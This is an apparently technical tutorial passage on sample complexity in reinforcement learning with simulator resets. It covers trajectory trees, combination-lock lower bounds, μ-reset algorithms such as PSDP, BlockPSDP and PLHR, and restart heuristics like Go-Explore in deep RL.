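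Spanning capacity largely determines how many samples a learner with a simulator needs. Writing C for the capacity and ignoring the failure probability, Jia and colleagues prove that the best algorithm needs at least about C/ε² and at most about H · C · log|Π|/ε² samples in the worst environment. The lower bound holds even with a generative model, while the algorithm that achieves the upper bound needs only a local simulator. Querying unseen states can therefore reduce the worst-case number of samples by at most a factor of about H · log|Π|.

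The algorithm adapts the *trajectory tree*, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 1999:

1. Start an episode and save the first state.
2. In each saved state, list the actions that a candidate could take there, counting only candidates that would have taken the earlier actions on the path. Reload the state, play each listed action once, and save the reward and the next state.
3. Continue until step H.
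4. For every candidate, follow its choices through the tree and add up the rewards.
5. Repeat with new trees, and return the candidate with the highest average.

A policy's path through a tree has the same distribution as an ordinary episode, so each average is an unbiased estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 · ln(2|Π|/δ)/ε² trees are enough. For the 20 million override policies, with ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, this is about 4,100 trees. A tree has at most 2 pairs at step 1, 3 at step 2 and so on up to 21 at step 20, or 230 in all. The learner therefore needs at most about 943,000 transitions, compared with 400 million to run every candidate once.

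Sparse sampling also builds a tree from saved states, but it picks the best-looking action at every branch and needs many draws per action to do so reliably. The trajectory tree method chooses only once, at the end, by comparing the policies' average returns over thousands of trees, so one draw per action is enough. The chosen policy then runs without the simulator. The method also works when checkpoints restore the state of the random number generator, as long as each tree starts with a new seed. The branches of a tree then use the same random numbers, but each path is still a valid episode.

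The lower bound comes from hiding a reward that is better by ε at one of the C pairs. Querying one pair gives no information about the others, and detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² draws.

### What online learners lose

If transitions are deterministic and episodes always start in the same state, an online learner can build the same tree by replaying its actions. Otherwise, in a huge state space, it observes only one branch from each state and must learn about the rest by other means.

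For the override policies, the learner can instead work without resets by picking a step at random, playing the override there whatever the state, and playing the default action at every other step. A candidate overrides at most once in an episode, so its actions in that episode always match those of one of these H policies or of the policy that never overrides. Because there are so few policies, about H³/ε² episodes are enough for importance weighting, ignoring logarithmic factors. Resets therefore save only a polynomial factor for this set of candidates.

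Jia and colleagues call the general version of this the *sunflower property*. A set of candidate policies has this property if there is a small core of policies such that every candidate behaves like some core policy between visits to a few special states. Their online algorithm, POPLER, identifies the special states that are likely enough to matter, collects extra data from those, and uses importance weighting for the rest. It needs polynomially many episodes when the core, the number of special states and the spanning capacity are all small. Whether online learning requires the sunflower property is an open question.

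Low capacity alone is not enough. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with 2^(2H) combination locks, each with its own states, and start every episode in a random one. Each lock has two states per step, and the learner doesn't know which one indicates that it is still on course. In at least about a fraction ε of the locks, the best candidate policy's actions lead to a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. In every other case, the reward is 1 with probability 1/2.

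One trip through a lock therefore yields a string of unfamiliar states and a coin flip. An online learner will almost certainly never see that lock again, so it cannot try a second combination. It learns from each episode about roughly one of the candidates that behave distinctively in that lock, so in effect it has to test the candidates one at a time. A learner that can return to saved states can build a tree in the lock and test them all.

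The construction has a parameter ℓ of at least 2. There are about 1/ε^ℓ candidate policies, and an online learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε^ℓ episodes or 2^(H/3), whichever is smaller. The capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2), which does not depend on ε. For ℓ = 10, halving ε multiplies the online lower bound by 1,024 until it reaches 2^(H/3), while the bound for trajectory trees grows only about fourfold. Since ℓ can be arbitrarily large when the horizon is long enough, no polynomial in the capacity, H and 1/ε can bound the number of episodes an online learner needs.

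This separation is proved, unlike the one conjectured for SimGolf. However, it only describes growth, and its proof uses horizons of at least 100,000 steps and an ε below one in ten million, so it can't be used to estimate what resets would save on an ordinary task.

### A lock that saves cannot open

Spanning capacity describes a set of policies in the worst possible environment. Most sets of interest have exponential capacity, but a particular environment may be much easier, with low coverability. Jia and colleagues left open whether a learner with a simulator could exploit low coverability. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a combination lock with rich observations to prove that in general it cannot.

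One example is a combination lock with 30 steps, two actions and a reward of 1 at the end. Each step has a good state on the chain and a bad state that is a dead end. A learner that could see which state it was in would open this lock in at most 31 episodes.

The learner sees an image instead of the state. From the second step on, there are 2^60 (about 10^18) possible images per step. Of these, 2^30 (about a billion) belong to the good state and the rest to the bad state, but the learner does not know which are which. Its candidate policies are the 2^30 fixed sequences of actions, which ignore the images, and one of these sequences opens the lock.

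This problem has properties that suggest it should be easy. The images depend on only two hidden states per step, so coverability is 2 when counted over states, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues do, and at most 4 when counted over state-action pairs. Π contains the optimal policy. It is also policy complete, because the right action at the current step is never worse than the wrong one, whatever the learner plans to do later, and Π contains a sequence that takes that action.

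A local simulator lets the learner save the first image and try each action from it, which gives two new images. One of them is good, but both look equally unfamiliar and neither comes with a reward. Reloading produces more unfamiliar images. The learner could test an image by playing on from it until it reaches the reward, but that requires getting the other 29 actions right.

A generative model also lets the learner query images it has never seen. This is little help here, because bad images so outnumber good ones that a randomly chosen image has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being good. A query to a bad image leads to another bad image and reveals nothing about the combination. If half of the images were good, the learner could find the combination by working backwards, in fewer than 2,000 transitions on average. It would try actions on random images from the last step until one earned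 a reward, which would reveal the last right action. It would then move back one step, try both actions on random images there, and use the action it already knew to check where they led.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that any deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries in H to guarantee that it returns a candidate policy with value within 1/8 of the best. Li gives the full proof. With high probability, every image the learner picks itself is bad, and every image a transition produces is new. As long as both hold, the data look nearly the same whichever sequence opens the lock.

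The second condition eventually fails, and the learner can use this to find the right actions. Good images come from a much smaller set, so they start to repeat sooner. If the learner keeps reloading the first image and playing the right action, it sees a repeated image after about 41,000 draws on average. With the wrong action, a repeat would take more than a billion draws. Finding the right action at every step takes about 2.4 million transitions for 30 steps, far fewer than trying a billion sequences, but about 3 · 10^17 for 100 steps. For H steps, the number grows as 2^(H/2). The proof rules out success only below roughly 2^(H/4) transitions, so the minimum number needed lies between the two.

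An online learner can use the same method by replaying the actions it has already worked out and then testing the next one. This takes at most H times as many transitions. Saved states therefore remove only the need to replay, as they do in an ordinary combination lock.

### Why value functions escape the result

This result is consistent with SimGolf's guarantee, because a class that includes Q\* would have to contain far more information than the list of action sequences.

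In the lock, Q\* is 1 for the right action in a good image and 0 otherwise, so it identifies every good image. The learner does not know which billion images are good at each step, so a function class guaranteed to contain Q\* must cover every possible choice, which makes its size doubly exponential in H. SimGolf's bound depends on the logarithm of this size. For the 30-step lock, that logarithm is about 7 · 10^11, whereas the logarithm of the number of candidate policies is about 21.

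If someone could narrow the possibilities to a million value functions, the logarithm would be about 14 and SimGolf's guarantee would be polynomial again. A list of a million candidate decoders would also work, because this prior knowledge about which images belong together yields a small class of value functions.

### Policy gradients without a value model

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the weights of a policy network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. In the lock, nearly every episode earns 0, so there are rarely any rewarded actions to reinforce. Earlier work described this as a weakness of policy-gradient methods, because their gradients vanish when rewards are rare. The result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues is broader and applies to every way of searching a set of policies, so in general neither a better optimiser nor a simulator that can reload states will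 fix the problem.

Anyone planning to add save and reload functions to a policy-gradient program for a task with rare rewards may want to run the current policy a few thousand times first. If some runs earn a reward, the method has rewards to learn from. If none do and the observations hardly ever repeat, saves alone may not help, and the effort is probably better spent on a model that recognises when two observations show the same situation. Many policy-gradient programs already train a value network, mainly to reduce noise, but a network that has only seen rewards of 0 will predict 0 everywhere. SimGolf makes more progress with values because it is also optimistic.

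Outside help, such as a supplied distribution of starting states or an expert who knows Q\*, can replace a value model. Jia and colleagues show that if the learner sees the optimal values of all actions in the states it visits, and Π contains the optimal policy, the number of samples needed grows only with log|Π| and polynomially in H and 1/ε. In the lock, the expert's values reveal the right action at every step, so one episode is enough. If Π does not contain the optimal policy, the learner may still need about as many samples as the spanning capacity, even with the expert's help.

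For a restricted set of policies, such as a trusted controller with a few optional overrides, trajectory trees may be enough. To check, the user can grow a few trees and count the state-action pairs at each step. If the count levels off or rises slowly, the method is practical for that environment, even if the worst-case capacity is large. If the count doubles at every step, a 30-step tree will need about two billion transitions, and a smaller set of candidates or information about values would be worth looking for.

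## Adding a supplied distribution of starting states

In the lock with images, a local simulator is not enough because the learner never obtains a good image close to the reward. Recordings of successful runs would supply such images. The learner could start at the last step, find out which action gives the reward, and work backwards from there.

The μ-reset protocol supplies a distribution μ_h of starting states for each step h. If the states come from demonstrations, μ_h is the distribution of the demonstrators' states at step h, and each recorded state is one draw from it. Restarting many times from the same thousand recordings therefore reveals little about the states that the recordings missed.

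### Measuring how well μ covers the environment

The usual measure is concentrability:

C_conc = max over π in Π, h and x of d^π_h(x) / μ_h(x).

Here d^π_h(x) is the probability that policy π is in state x at step h. Coverability, defined over states, is the smallest concentrability any μ can achieve. A learner with μ-resets must use the μ it is given, which may have much larger concentrability.

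In the castle game, suppose μ splits step 2 evenly between the courtyard and the ditch. At step 3, it gives the kitchen a probability of 0.4 and the other three rooms 0.2 each. A policy that always reaches the kitchen has a ratio of 1/0.4 = 2.5 there, and one that always reaches the cellar has a ratio of 5. If every candidate goes left at the gate, the cellar doesn't count and the concentrability is 2.5. If μ gave the kitchen zero probability, the concentrability would be infinite.

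Li compares this measure with two stricter ones. *All-policy concentrability* takes the maximum over every possible policy, not only the candidates, so in the example it is 5. *Pushforward concentrability* is defined like pushforward coverability, but with the supplied μ instead of the best possible one:

C_push = max over h, x, a and x′ of P(x′ | x, a) / μ_h(x′).

Pushforward concentrability differs from the other two measures if, for example, the lock opens once in a hundred tries and the vault leads to a treasury. No policy reaches the treasury more than 1% of the time, so a μ that gives it 1% covers it perfectly by the first two measures. But a player who is already in the vault always reaches the treasury, so the treasury's pushforward ratio is 100. For any μ, concentrability is at most all-policy concentrability, which is at most pushforward concentrability.

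### Choosing a policy from the last step backwards

Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming* (2003), call μ a "baseline distribution" that indicates roughly how often a good policy visits each state. Their algorithm, PSDP, settles the last step first:

1. Draw n states from μ_H. Play a random action in each and record the reward.
2. Score every candidate policy by adding up the rewards from the draws in which it would have chosen the same action. Keep the rule that the highest-scoring candidate uses at step H.
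3. Go back one step. Draw n states from μ at that step, play a random action in each, then follow the rules already chosen until the end. Score the candidates by the total reward and keep the best rule for this step.
4. Repeat until step 1.

The rules for different steps may come from different candidates. The final policy simply follows them in order and does not need the simulator.

The castle game has no choice at step 3. At step 2, draws from the courtyard average 0.6 points for the door and 0.5 for the lock, so PSDP keeps a rule that takes the door. At the gate, it then compares 0.6 for left with 0.55 for right and chooses left.

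The guarantee relies on an identity called the performance difference lemma. If an agent follows the best policy for the first few steps and the learned policy from then on, switching one step earlier can change its expected reward. The losses from switching earlier, summed over all steps, equal the learned policy's shortfall. For example, suppose the learned policy goes right at the gate and would pick the lock in the courtyard. Switching at the courtyard rather than after it lowers the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.5, a loss of 0.1. Switching at the gate rather than at the courtyard raises it from 0.5 to 0.55, a loss of −0.05. The losses add up to 0.05, which is the learned policy's shortfall of 0.6 − 0.55.

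Only states that the best policy visits appear in this sum. PSDP controls the average loss over μ, and a loss at a state that the best policy visits can be at most C_conc times its share of that average. With n draws per step, the average loss is about √(A · log|Π| / n). The proof that Krishnamurthy and colleagues give bounds the final shortfall by this number times H · C_conc, if Π is policy complete. Over H steps, the total is therefore of order

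A · H³ · C_conc² · log|Π| / ε²

partial episodes, ignoring constants and the failure probability. With two actions, 20 steps, a concentrability of 4, a million candidates and ε = 0.1, this is about 350 million. Testing each candidate separately takes about 100 million full episodes, so PSDP's bound is no improvement for a set this small. With 10^12 candidates, PSDP's bound only doubles, while separate tests take 10^14 episodes.

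In the proof, the ratio for the best policy alone can replace C_conc. This helps when demonstrations come from an expert, because μ does not have to cover the states that weaker policies reach by mistake. Completeness also does not have to hold exactly. If the best available rule at each step falls short of the best possible one by 0.001 on average over μ, the example's final shortfall grows by at most 4 · 20 · 0.001 = 0.08.

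Bagnell and colleagues demonstrated PSDP on grid worlds with hidden information, a simulated walking robot and a task that involves balancing two poles.

Conservative Policy Iteration (CPI), described in Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, is a slightly older method for the same setting. It starts with any policy and searches for a candidate whose actions would do better on average in the states that the current policy reaches from μ. It mixes a small share of the candidate into the current policy and repeats until no candidate offers a noticeable gain. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022) list CPI's sample requirement as growing with log|Π|/ε⁴ and reduce it to log|Π|/ε³ with a version that uses less noisy estimates, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 8 instead of 16.

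### A two-step game in which PSDP picks the wrong policy

Policy completeness is a lot to ask, and it would be convenient if a set that merely contains the optimal policy were enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an example with two steps in which PSDP then fails. One version of it has these rules:

| Room | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S (step 1, the true start) | Go to A | Go to B |
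| U (step 1, unreachable) | Go to B | Go to D |
| A (step 2) | 0 points | 0.01 points |
| B (step 2) | 1 point | 1.01 points |
| D (step 2) | 0 points | 1.01 points |

The points are averages of random rewards. At step 1, μ gives S probability 1/4 and U probability 3/4. At step 2, it gives A and B probability 1/2 each. Concentrability is 4. Each candidate policy plays one fixed action at step 1 and one at step 2, regardless of the room. Always playing action 1 is optimal from every room, so the candidate set contains the optimal policy.

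At step 2, action 0 averages 0.5 points over μ and action 1 averages 0.51. With a few hundred noisy draws, PSDP is almost as likely to choose action 0 as action 1. If it chooses action 0, it loses only 0.01 points on average over μ.

PSDP then goes back to step 1. From S, action 0 now leads to 0 points and action 1 to 1 point. From U, these outcomes are reversed. Since U has three quarters of the probability, action 0 averages 0.75 points and action 1 averages 0.25, so PSDP chooses action 0 again. From the true start, the resulting policy earns 0 points, while the optimal policy earns 1.01.

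After the small mistake at step 2, the best response would have been to play 1 in S and 0 in U. No candidate does that, so the set isn't policy complete. With a policy complete set, PSDP would have earned 1 point from S and lost only 0.01. PSDP could detect the 0.01 difference with more draws, but the game's designer can always make it smaller. CPI also fails if it begins with the policy that always plays 0, because no change offers a noticeable gain on average and it stops immediately.

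The learner could avoid this trap by using the true start instead of μ at step 1, but adding one forced move into S before the two steps brings the trap back.

Room U seems to cause the problem, and states taken from real runs would never include it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call μ *admissible* if some mixture of the candidate policies visits states with exactly the probabilities in μ. With an admissible μ and an optimal policy in Π, PSDP eventually finds a near-optimal policy, but the number of samples it needs can grow as concentrability to a power proportional to H. They also show that PSDP cannot avoid this exponential growth, even when pushforward concentrability is bounded. In an instance of their hard environment with five decisions and a pushforward concentrability of 20, an average error of 0.0001 per step can lead to a final shortfall of more than 0.57.

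These environments have so few states that simple online methods for small tables solve them, as Li's thesis points out. The failure therefore comes from working backwards with a restricted set of rules, and it does not yet show whether a better algorithm could succeed.

### Unreachable states that hide the answer

When Π is not guaranteed to contain the optimal policy, μ-resets are not enough for any algorithm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove this with another lock whose states appear as constantly changing images. The candidate policies are again all fixed sequences of actions, one of which is correct.

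Besides the good and bad states, the lock has *distractor* states, which no policy can reach from the start. They behave like good states until the end. The right action leads to the next distractor state and a wrong one leads to a bad state. At the last step, the rewards are as follows:

| Last state | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 |
| Distractor | 0 | 1 |
| Bad | 1 or 0, equally likely | 1 or 0, equally likely |

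When the start is drawn from μ, the learner earns a reward of 1 half the time, whatever actions it plays. The start is good with probability 1/4, distractor with probability 1/4 and bad with probability 1/2. If the learner plays every action correctly, it earns 1 from a good start, 0 from a distractor start, and 0 or 1 with equal probability from a bad start. If it gets only the last action wrong, the good and distractor starts swap rewards. If it makes any earlier mistake, every run ends in a bad state, where the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

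Runs from μ therefore look like fair coin flips whatever the learner does. The learner also gets almost no information from the transitions, because the images hardly ever repeat. Only runs from the true start depend on the sequence, and there the learner has to guess the whole sequence. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a candidate within 1/16 of the best needs a number of samples exponential in H, even though concentrability is only 6.

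The proof works only if the policy set Π does not contain the optimal policy. At the last step, the best action in a distractor state is the opposite of the best action in a good state, so an optimal policy has to depend on the image, and no policy in Π does. As of 2025, it was not known whether μ-resets are enough when Π contains the optimal policy.

### The answer for sets that contain the optimal policy

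In August 2026, Li settled the question with results obtained using GPT 5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. The answer depends on which measure of coverage is small.

Small all-policy concentrability is not enough for efficient learning, even if the policy class contains the optimal policy. Li constructs environments where this coefficient is at most 4, yet the learner needs a number of trajectories exponential in the horizon H to find a policy within 1/8 of the best. Ordinary concentrability is never larger, so it is also at most 4 in these environments, and assuming that it is small is not enough either.

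The hard environment is a combination lock with two halves. From the true start, the learner earns 1/2 if its first H/2 actions are right and 0 otherwise. Li adds unreachable *verifier* states to the first half to keep the learner from solving the lock by starting from μ in the middle and working backwards. From a verifier state, an action sequence earns 1/2 if it is wrong in the first half, and 0 if it is right in the first half but wrong at any step that matters in the second.

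Choosing the right actions in the first half thus raises the reward from good starts and lowers it from verifier starts by the same amount. The two effects cancel unless the learner also knows the right actions for the second half. It can't learn those separately, because μ includes no verifier states in that half. Unlike the distractor lock, this lock has a single action sequence that is optimal in every state.

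Pushforward concentrability rules out this trick because the last verifier state of the first half has a transition to a verifier state in the second half, which μ would also have to cover. Li shows that with bounded C_push and a fixed number of actions, the best possible dependence on the horizon is exponential in √H instead of H (10 instead of 100 for a 100-step horizon).

### Learning several steps at once

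The improvement comes from a method called BlockPSDP. PSDP's errors grow because it fits each rule to the later rules it has already learned, so a small flaw in a later rule can lead to a much worse choice earlier, as in the two-step game. Li shows that the average shortfall over μ can grow by a factor of C_push with each step back. If C_push is 8 and there are 16 steps, an error at the last step can grow by a factor of 8^15, or about 35 trillion, by the first step.

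BlockPSDP divides the episode into K blocks of L steps and chooses the rules for a whole block at once:

1. Start at the beginning of the last block from a state drawn from μ. Play random actions until the block ends and record the total reward.
2. Estimate each candidate's value from the runs in which it would have played the same L actions. Keep the best candidate's rules for this block.
3. Go back one block. Play random actions there, then follow the rules already chosen for later blocks. Choose this block's rules in the same way.

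Errors now multiply only at the K − 1 boundaries between blocks. With four blocks of four steps, the factor is 8³ = 512. However, a run matches a given candidate with probability only 1/A^L, so longer blocks waste more runs. The argument also requires Π to contain the optimal policy. That policy is at least as good as the learned one in every state, so gains in some states can't cancel losses in others.

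To bring the final error down to ε, each block's error must be smaller by the growth factor, and the number of runs grows with the square of that factor. The total is of order

A^L · C_push^(2(K−1)) · K³ · log|Π| / ε²

trajectories. Li sets L and K to √H and rounds the result up to a simpler bound:

(A · C_push)^(2√H) · H^(3/2) · log(H|Π|/δ) / ε².

For A = 2, C_push = 8 and H = 16, the first factor is 16^8, or about 4.3 billion. Importance weighting over the full episode has a factor of only A^H = 65,536, so the theorem offers no improvement at this size. With the same A and C_push, the theorem's first factor is smaller only when H exceeds 64.

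Choosing the block length to fit the problem does better. The table leaves out log|Π|/ε² and constants:

| Blocks (K) | 16 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (importance weighting) | 65,536 | 1.8 · 10^19 |
| 2 | 131,072 | 2.2 · 10^12 |
| 4 | 268 million | 1.1 · 10^12 |
| 8 | 9.0 · 10^15 | 5.8 · 10^17 |
| One per step, as in PSDP | 1.0 · 10^31 | 3.2 · 10^119 |

Each extra boundary multiplies the number of trajectories by C_push² = 64, while each extra step in a block multiplies it by 2, so a few long blocks need the fewest trajectories. Covering 64 steps still takes about a trillion, before counting the remaining factors.

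Li's matching lower bound uses a secret key of L actions, which the learner must repeat in each of K blocks. Unreachable decoy states hide the reward for completing each block. The learner can escape the decoys only in the last block, where the remaining signal has shrunk by a factor of 4 for every block. It must either guess the key, which takes about 2^L tries, or detect the faint signal, which takes a number of draws exponential in K. Guessing is easy with 100 steps in 10 blocks, since there are only 1,024 possible keys, but 10,000 steps in 100 blocks allow about 10^30.

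### Combining μ with saved states

A simulator that can load a demonstrator's state can usually reload the learner's own states too. The learner then has hybrid resets, which solve the distractor lock easily.

In the version with 30 steps, the learner draws an image from μ at the last step and plays the same action from it 20 times. A good or distractor image gives the same reward every time, while a bad image almost certainly gives a mixture of rewards. With μ-resets alone, the learner would see each image only once and could not tell a reliable reward from a random one.

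Next, the learner draws an image at step 29, tries an action, and tests the resulting image in the same way. If the rewards are constant, the action was right. If neither action works, the image was bad and the learner draws another. It works back to step 1 in this way, using the actions it already knows to get from each new image to the last step.

In these tests, the learner still can't tell good images from distractors, because it doesn't know which of the two final actions is right. But from the true start it can reach only a good image, so one test shows which action is rewarded. The whole search takes about 30,000 transitions on average, compared with about a billion possible sequences to guess from.

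### PLHR and policy emulators

Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into a general algorithm, Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets (PLHR). It works in Block MDPs, where each image comes from one of a few hidden states, and requires no assumption about Π.

PLHR builds a *policy emulator*, a small artificial environment in which every candidate policy has nearly the same value as in the real one. The learner can then evaluate all candidates inside the emulator and return the best. The emulator does not have to reproduce the real transition probabilities, and doing so would require samples in proportion to the number of possible images. The trajectory trees from the previous section also form a policy emulator, but their size depends on spanning capacity, which can be exponential in H.

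The emulator's states are real images, and PLHR fills in the transitions from the last step to the first:

1. Draw a set of images from μ at every step. Reload each one and try every action many times to estimate its immediate reward.
2. For every pair of images at a given step, find the *test policy* whose predicted values differ most between the two.
3. Take an image and an action from the step before. Reload the image, play the action, and save the images that follow.
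4. Run the test policies from each of these new images. Match it to the images in the emulator whose predicted values agree with the results.
5. Choose transition probabilities over the emulator's images that fit these matches.
6. Check the test policies for the current step against real runs. If a prediction is wrong, find the transition responsible, correct it, and resume from the latest step that changed.

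With the test policies, checking whether two images are interchangeable takes far fewer samples than running every candidate policy from both. One only has to run the policy that differs most between them, because if it shows no difference, the others can't differ much either.

In step 5, two images can have the same value for every fixed sequence of actions even though a candidate plays left in one and right in the other. An emulator containing only the first image would give that candidate the wrong value. PLHR therefore also matches how often each candidate chooses each action within a group of similar images.

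The check in step 6 keeps errors from growing exponentially. Suppose predictions at one step may be off by 0.01. A test that relies on them can match an image to the wrong group and double the error, to 0.02 one step earlier and 0.04 the step before that. Over 20 steps, the error could grow a millionfold. Because PLHR holds its test policies to a fixed accuracy, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

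With S hidden states, PLHR finds a policy within ε of the best candidate using

C_push⁴ · S²⁴ · A³⁰ · H³⁹ / ε¹⁸

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which include log|Π|. This is polynomial, but when S, A, H and C_push are all 2 and ε is 0.5, it is already 2^115, or about 4 · 10^34. The size of the emulator is one reason. With C_push = 8, four hidden states, two actions and ε = 0.1, PLHR draws about 128,000 images per step even without constants and logarithms, which makes about 8 billion pairs to test.

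A simpler version needs about S⁵A²H⁵/ε² samples. It requires that transitions between hidden states are deterministic and that the learner can draw a new image of any hidden state it chooses. When there are few enough states to list, PLHR does not need saved states, because the learner can draw from μ until the state it needs comes up again.

Earlier methods for Block MDPs need only online access but, unlike PLHR, they require a list of decoders that includes the right one. The small models mentioned earlier, which exist whenever pushforward coverability is low, are also policy emulators, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't know how to build them with few samples outside Block MDPs, even with hybrid resets. Replacing pushforward concentrability with ordinary concentrability is also an open problem, because PLHR has to predict what follows every image in its emulator, including images that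 candidates rarely reach.

The table shows the position as of 2026. "Exponential" means that some environments require exponentially many samples even with good coverage.

| Candidate set Π | Local simulator, low coverability | μ-resets | Hybrid resets, low C_push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy complete | Exponential in H | Polynomial with low concentrability (PSDP) | Polynomial (PSDP) |
| Contains the optimal policy | Exponential in H | Exponential in H with low all-policy concentrability; exponential in √H with low C_push (Li) | Polynomial in Block MDPs (PLHR) |
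| No assumption | Exponential in H | Exponential in H, even with low C_push | Polynomial in Block MDPs (PLHR) |

### Checking a set of starting states

All the lower bounds for μ-resets that apply to every algorithm rely on starting states that no policy can reach, so they do not rule out a method that does better when every state in μ comes from a real run. This is a reason to prefer recorded states to ones that a designer placed by hand or a program varied at random.

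If μ may contain unreachable states, the user can compare the learned policy's average reward from μ with its average from the true start. In the two-step game, the policy that PSDP returns earns 0.75 from μ at step 1 and nothing from the true start. Such a gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove a problem, because it can also arise when μ contains states close to the goal.

With saved states, the user can take that closer look by loading some starting states from the same step, trying each action several times from each, and following the learned policy afterwards. In the two-step game, this shows that action 1 is better from S and action 0 is better from U, although every candidate treats the two states alike. When such differences are common, the set of candidates is not policy complete. The user can then add candidates that distinguish the two kinds of state, or remove the kind that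 real runs never reach from the starting distribution.

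## Choosing which states to restart from in deep reinforcement learning

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections don't cover neural networks. For a large network in a robot simulator, nobody knows how large the coverability is, whether the network can represent Q\*, or whether gradient descent will find the best fit. Practitioners still load a state and continue the simulation from it, but they choose the states by rules of thumb.

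A restart scheme must decide which states to save, which saved state to load next, and how often to start from the task's usual initial state instead. If the final policy must run without the simulator, the scheme must also train it to do so.

### Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player climbs through rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. The first points come only after a long series of correct moves, which made the game a standard test of exploration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blamed the poor results of earlier methods on two problems. A learner may forget how to get back to a promising area, or its random exploratory moves may stop it from getting there. Their method, Go-Explore, avoids both by loading a save:

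1. Shrink every game frame to a small, coarse grayscale image. Frames that look the same after shrinking belong to the same *cell*.
2. Keep one saved state per cell, along with the actions that led to it.
3. Pick a cell at random, with probability proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier exploration runs that visited it.
4. Load its state and take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
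5. Save a state for each new cell. If the run reached a known cell with a higher score or in fewer steps, replace the old save.

Go-Explore is a tenth as likely to choose a cell that 99 runs have visited as a new one. The archive becomes too large if every frame has its own cell, but the learner has nowhere new to return to if all frames share one. Go-Explore avoids both problems by adjusting how much it shrinks the frames as it runs.

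This phase produces a list of actions that works in a deterministic game. To get a policy, Ecoffet and colleagues used the *backward algorithm*, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen published in 2018. As *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021) describes it, training starts near the end of a recorded run, where the network only has to learn the last segment. The starting point then moves back until the network can play from the beginning. Ecoffet and colleagues kept sticky actions on during this training, so the network had to cope with random disturbances. *Go-Explore* (2019) shows this step failing with one recorded run and succeeding with ten.

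The final policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method tested with sticky actions and 4,753 for an average human. When the cells were based on the player's room, position, level and keys instead of shrunken frames, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Reaching these scores took 30 billion frames for each policy without that extra game knowledge. Ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each produced the recordings, and training then took another 10 billion frames, so a third of the total went into making the policy work without saves.

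Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, found no reward in a billion frames. Adding a bonus for visiting new cells did not help, even with 2 billion frames. Go-Explore found successful runs for all four shelves within 20 million frames, and 198 of the 200 policies it then trained were reliable.

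Some of Go-Explore's success comes from keeping a record of places to return to, which does not require a simulator that can load saves. In another version, a network learns to travel back to a chosen cell by playing the game. With the same kind of game knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far below 1.7 million but well above the earlier record.

### Restarting where the learner is uncertain

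Go-Explore's choice of states depends on a good definition of cells. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues proposed a more general rule called *uncertainty-first local planning* (UFLP), which works with most existing learning algorithms:

1. With probability p_init, begin at the true start.
2. Otherwise, draw B states at random from the saved ones and load the one where the learner is most uncertain.
3. Take the most uncertain action there, or a random one, then let the learning algorithm play and learn as usual.

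Setting p_init to 1 gives ordinary online learning, and setting B to 1 gives restarts from random saved states.

Uncertainty can be measured by the disagreement among several value networks or by visit counts for coarse images. A third measure uses random features to compute the score used to decide whether a core set covers a state-action pair, then takes its square root. A fourth, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar images, so its error indicates novelty.

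The first test was Deep Sea, a 50-step grid like the treasure-chest problem described earlier. Within 300,000 steps, only one of four online learners earned a return clearly above zero. That learner trained an ensemble of value networks, which helps it explore well even without restarts. Restarts greatly improved all four. With restarts, the number of steps the ensemble learner needed grew as about N^2.47, where N is the width of the grid. This is close to the best possible rate, N².

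On Atari, a distributional double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ran with and without restarts. Both versions ran for the same number of steps, 1 billion on Montezuma's Revenge and 200 million on each of the other games. The table gives the average final scores over five seeds (independent training runs) with 95% confidence intervals. The final policies played without saves.

| Game | Online | Restarts, visit counts | Restarts, RND |
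|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,421 ± 870 | 6,235 ± 861 | 5,534 ± 118 |
| PrivateEye | 88,258 ± 15,909 | 100,645 ± 62 | 100,571 ± 93 |
| Venture | 1,793 ± 37 | 1,803 ± 50 | 1,691 ± 33 |
| Pitfall | −1 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 | −2 ± 2 |

Restarts with visit counts raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge by 41% and made results on PrivateEye much more consistent. They made little difference on Venture, where rewards are more frequent. No version learned to score on Pitfall, possibly because the screen does not show everything the player needs to know.

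The best p_init was usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Never starting an episode from the true initial state worked badly on Montezuma's Revenge, probably because the learner forgot how to play the opening. A learner that already received a novelty bonus, however, did best with p_init at 0.7.

Restarting from uncertain states clearly beat restarting from random ones on Deep Sea and Montezuma's Revenge. On a hard version of a pole-balancing task, the ensemble learner did equally well with either, so the gain there came mainly from not having to travel to the saved state.

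### Other ways to rank states

A learner can also use saved states to estimate the value of actions more precisely. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced the *vine* method, which picks some states from recent runs, tries several actions from each and continues the run after each action. All the runs from one state use the same random numbers, so differences in reward come mostly from the actions. The estimates are much less noisy, but they take far more simulator calls. The vine method does not direct the learner to unfamiliar states, so it would not solve Montezuma's Revenge by itself.

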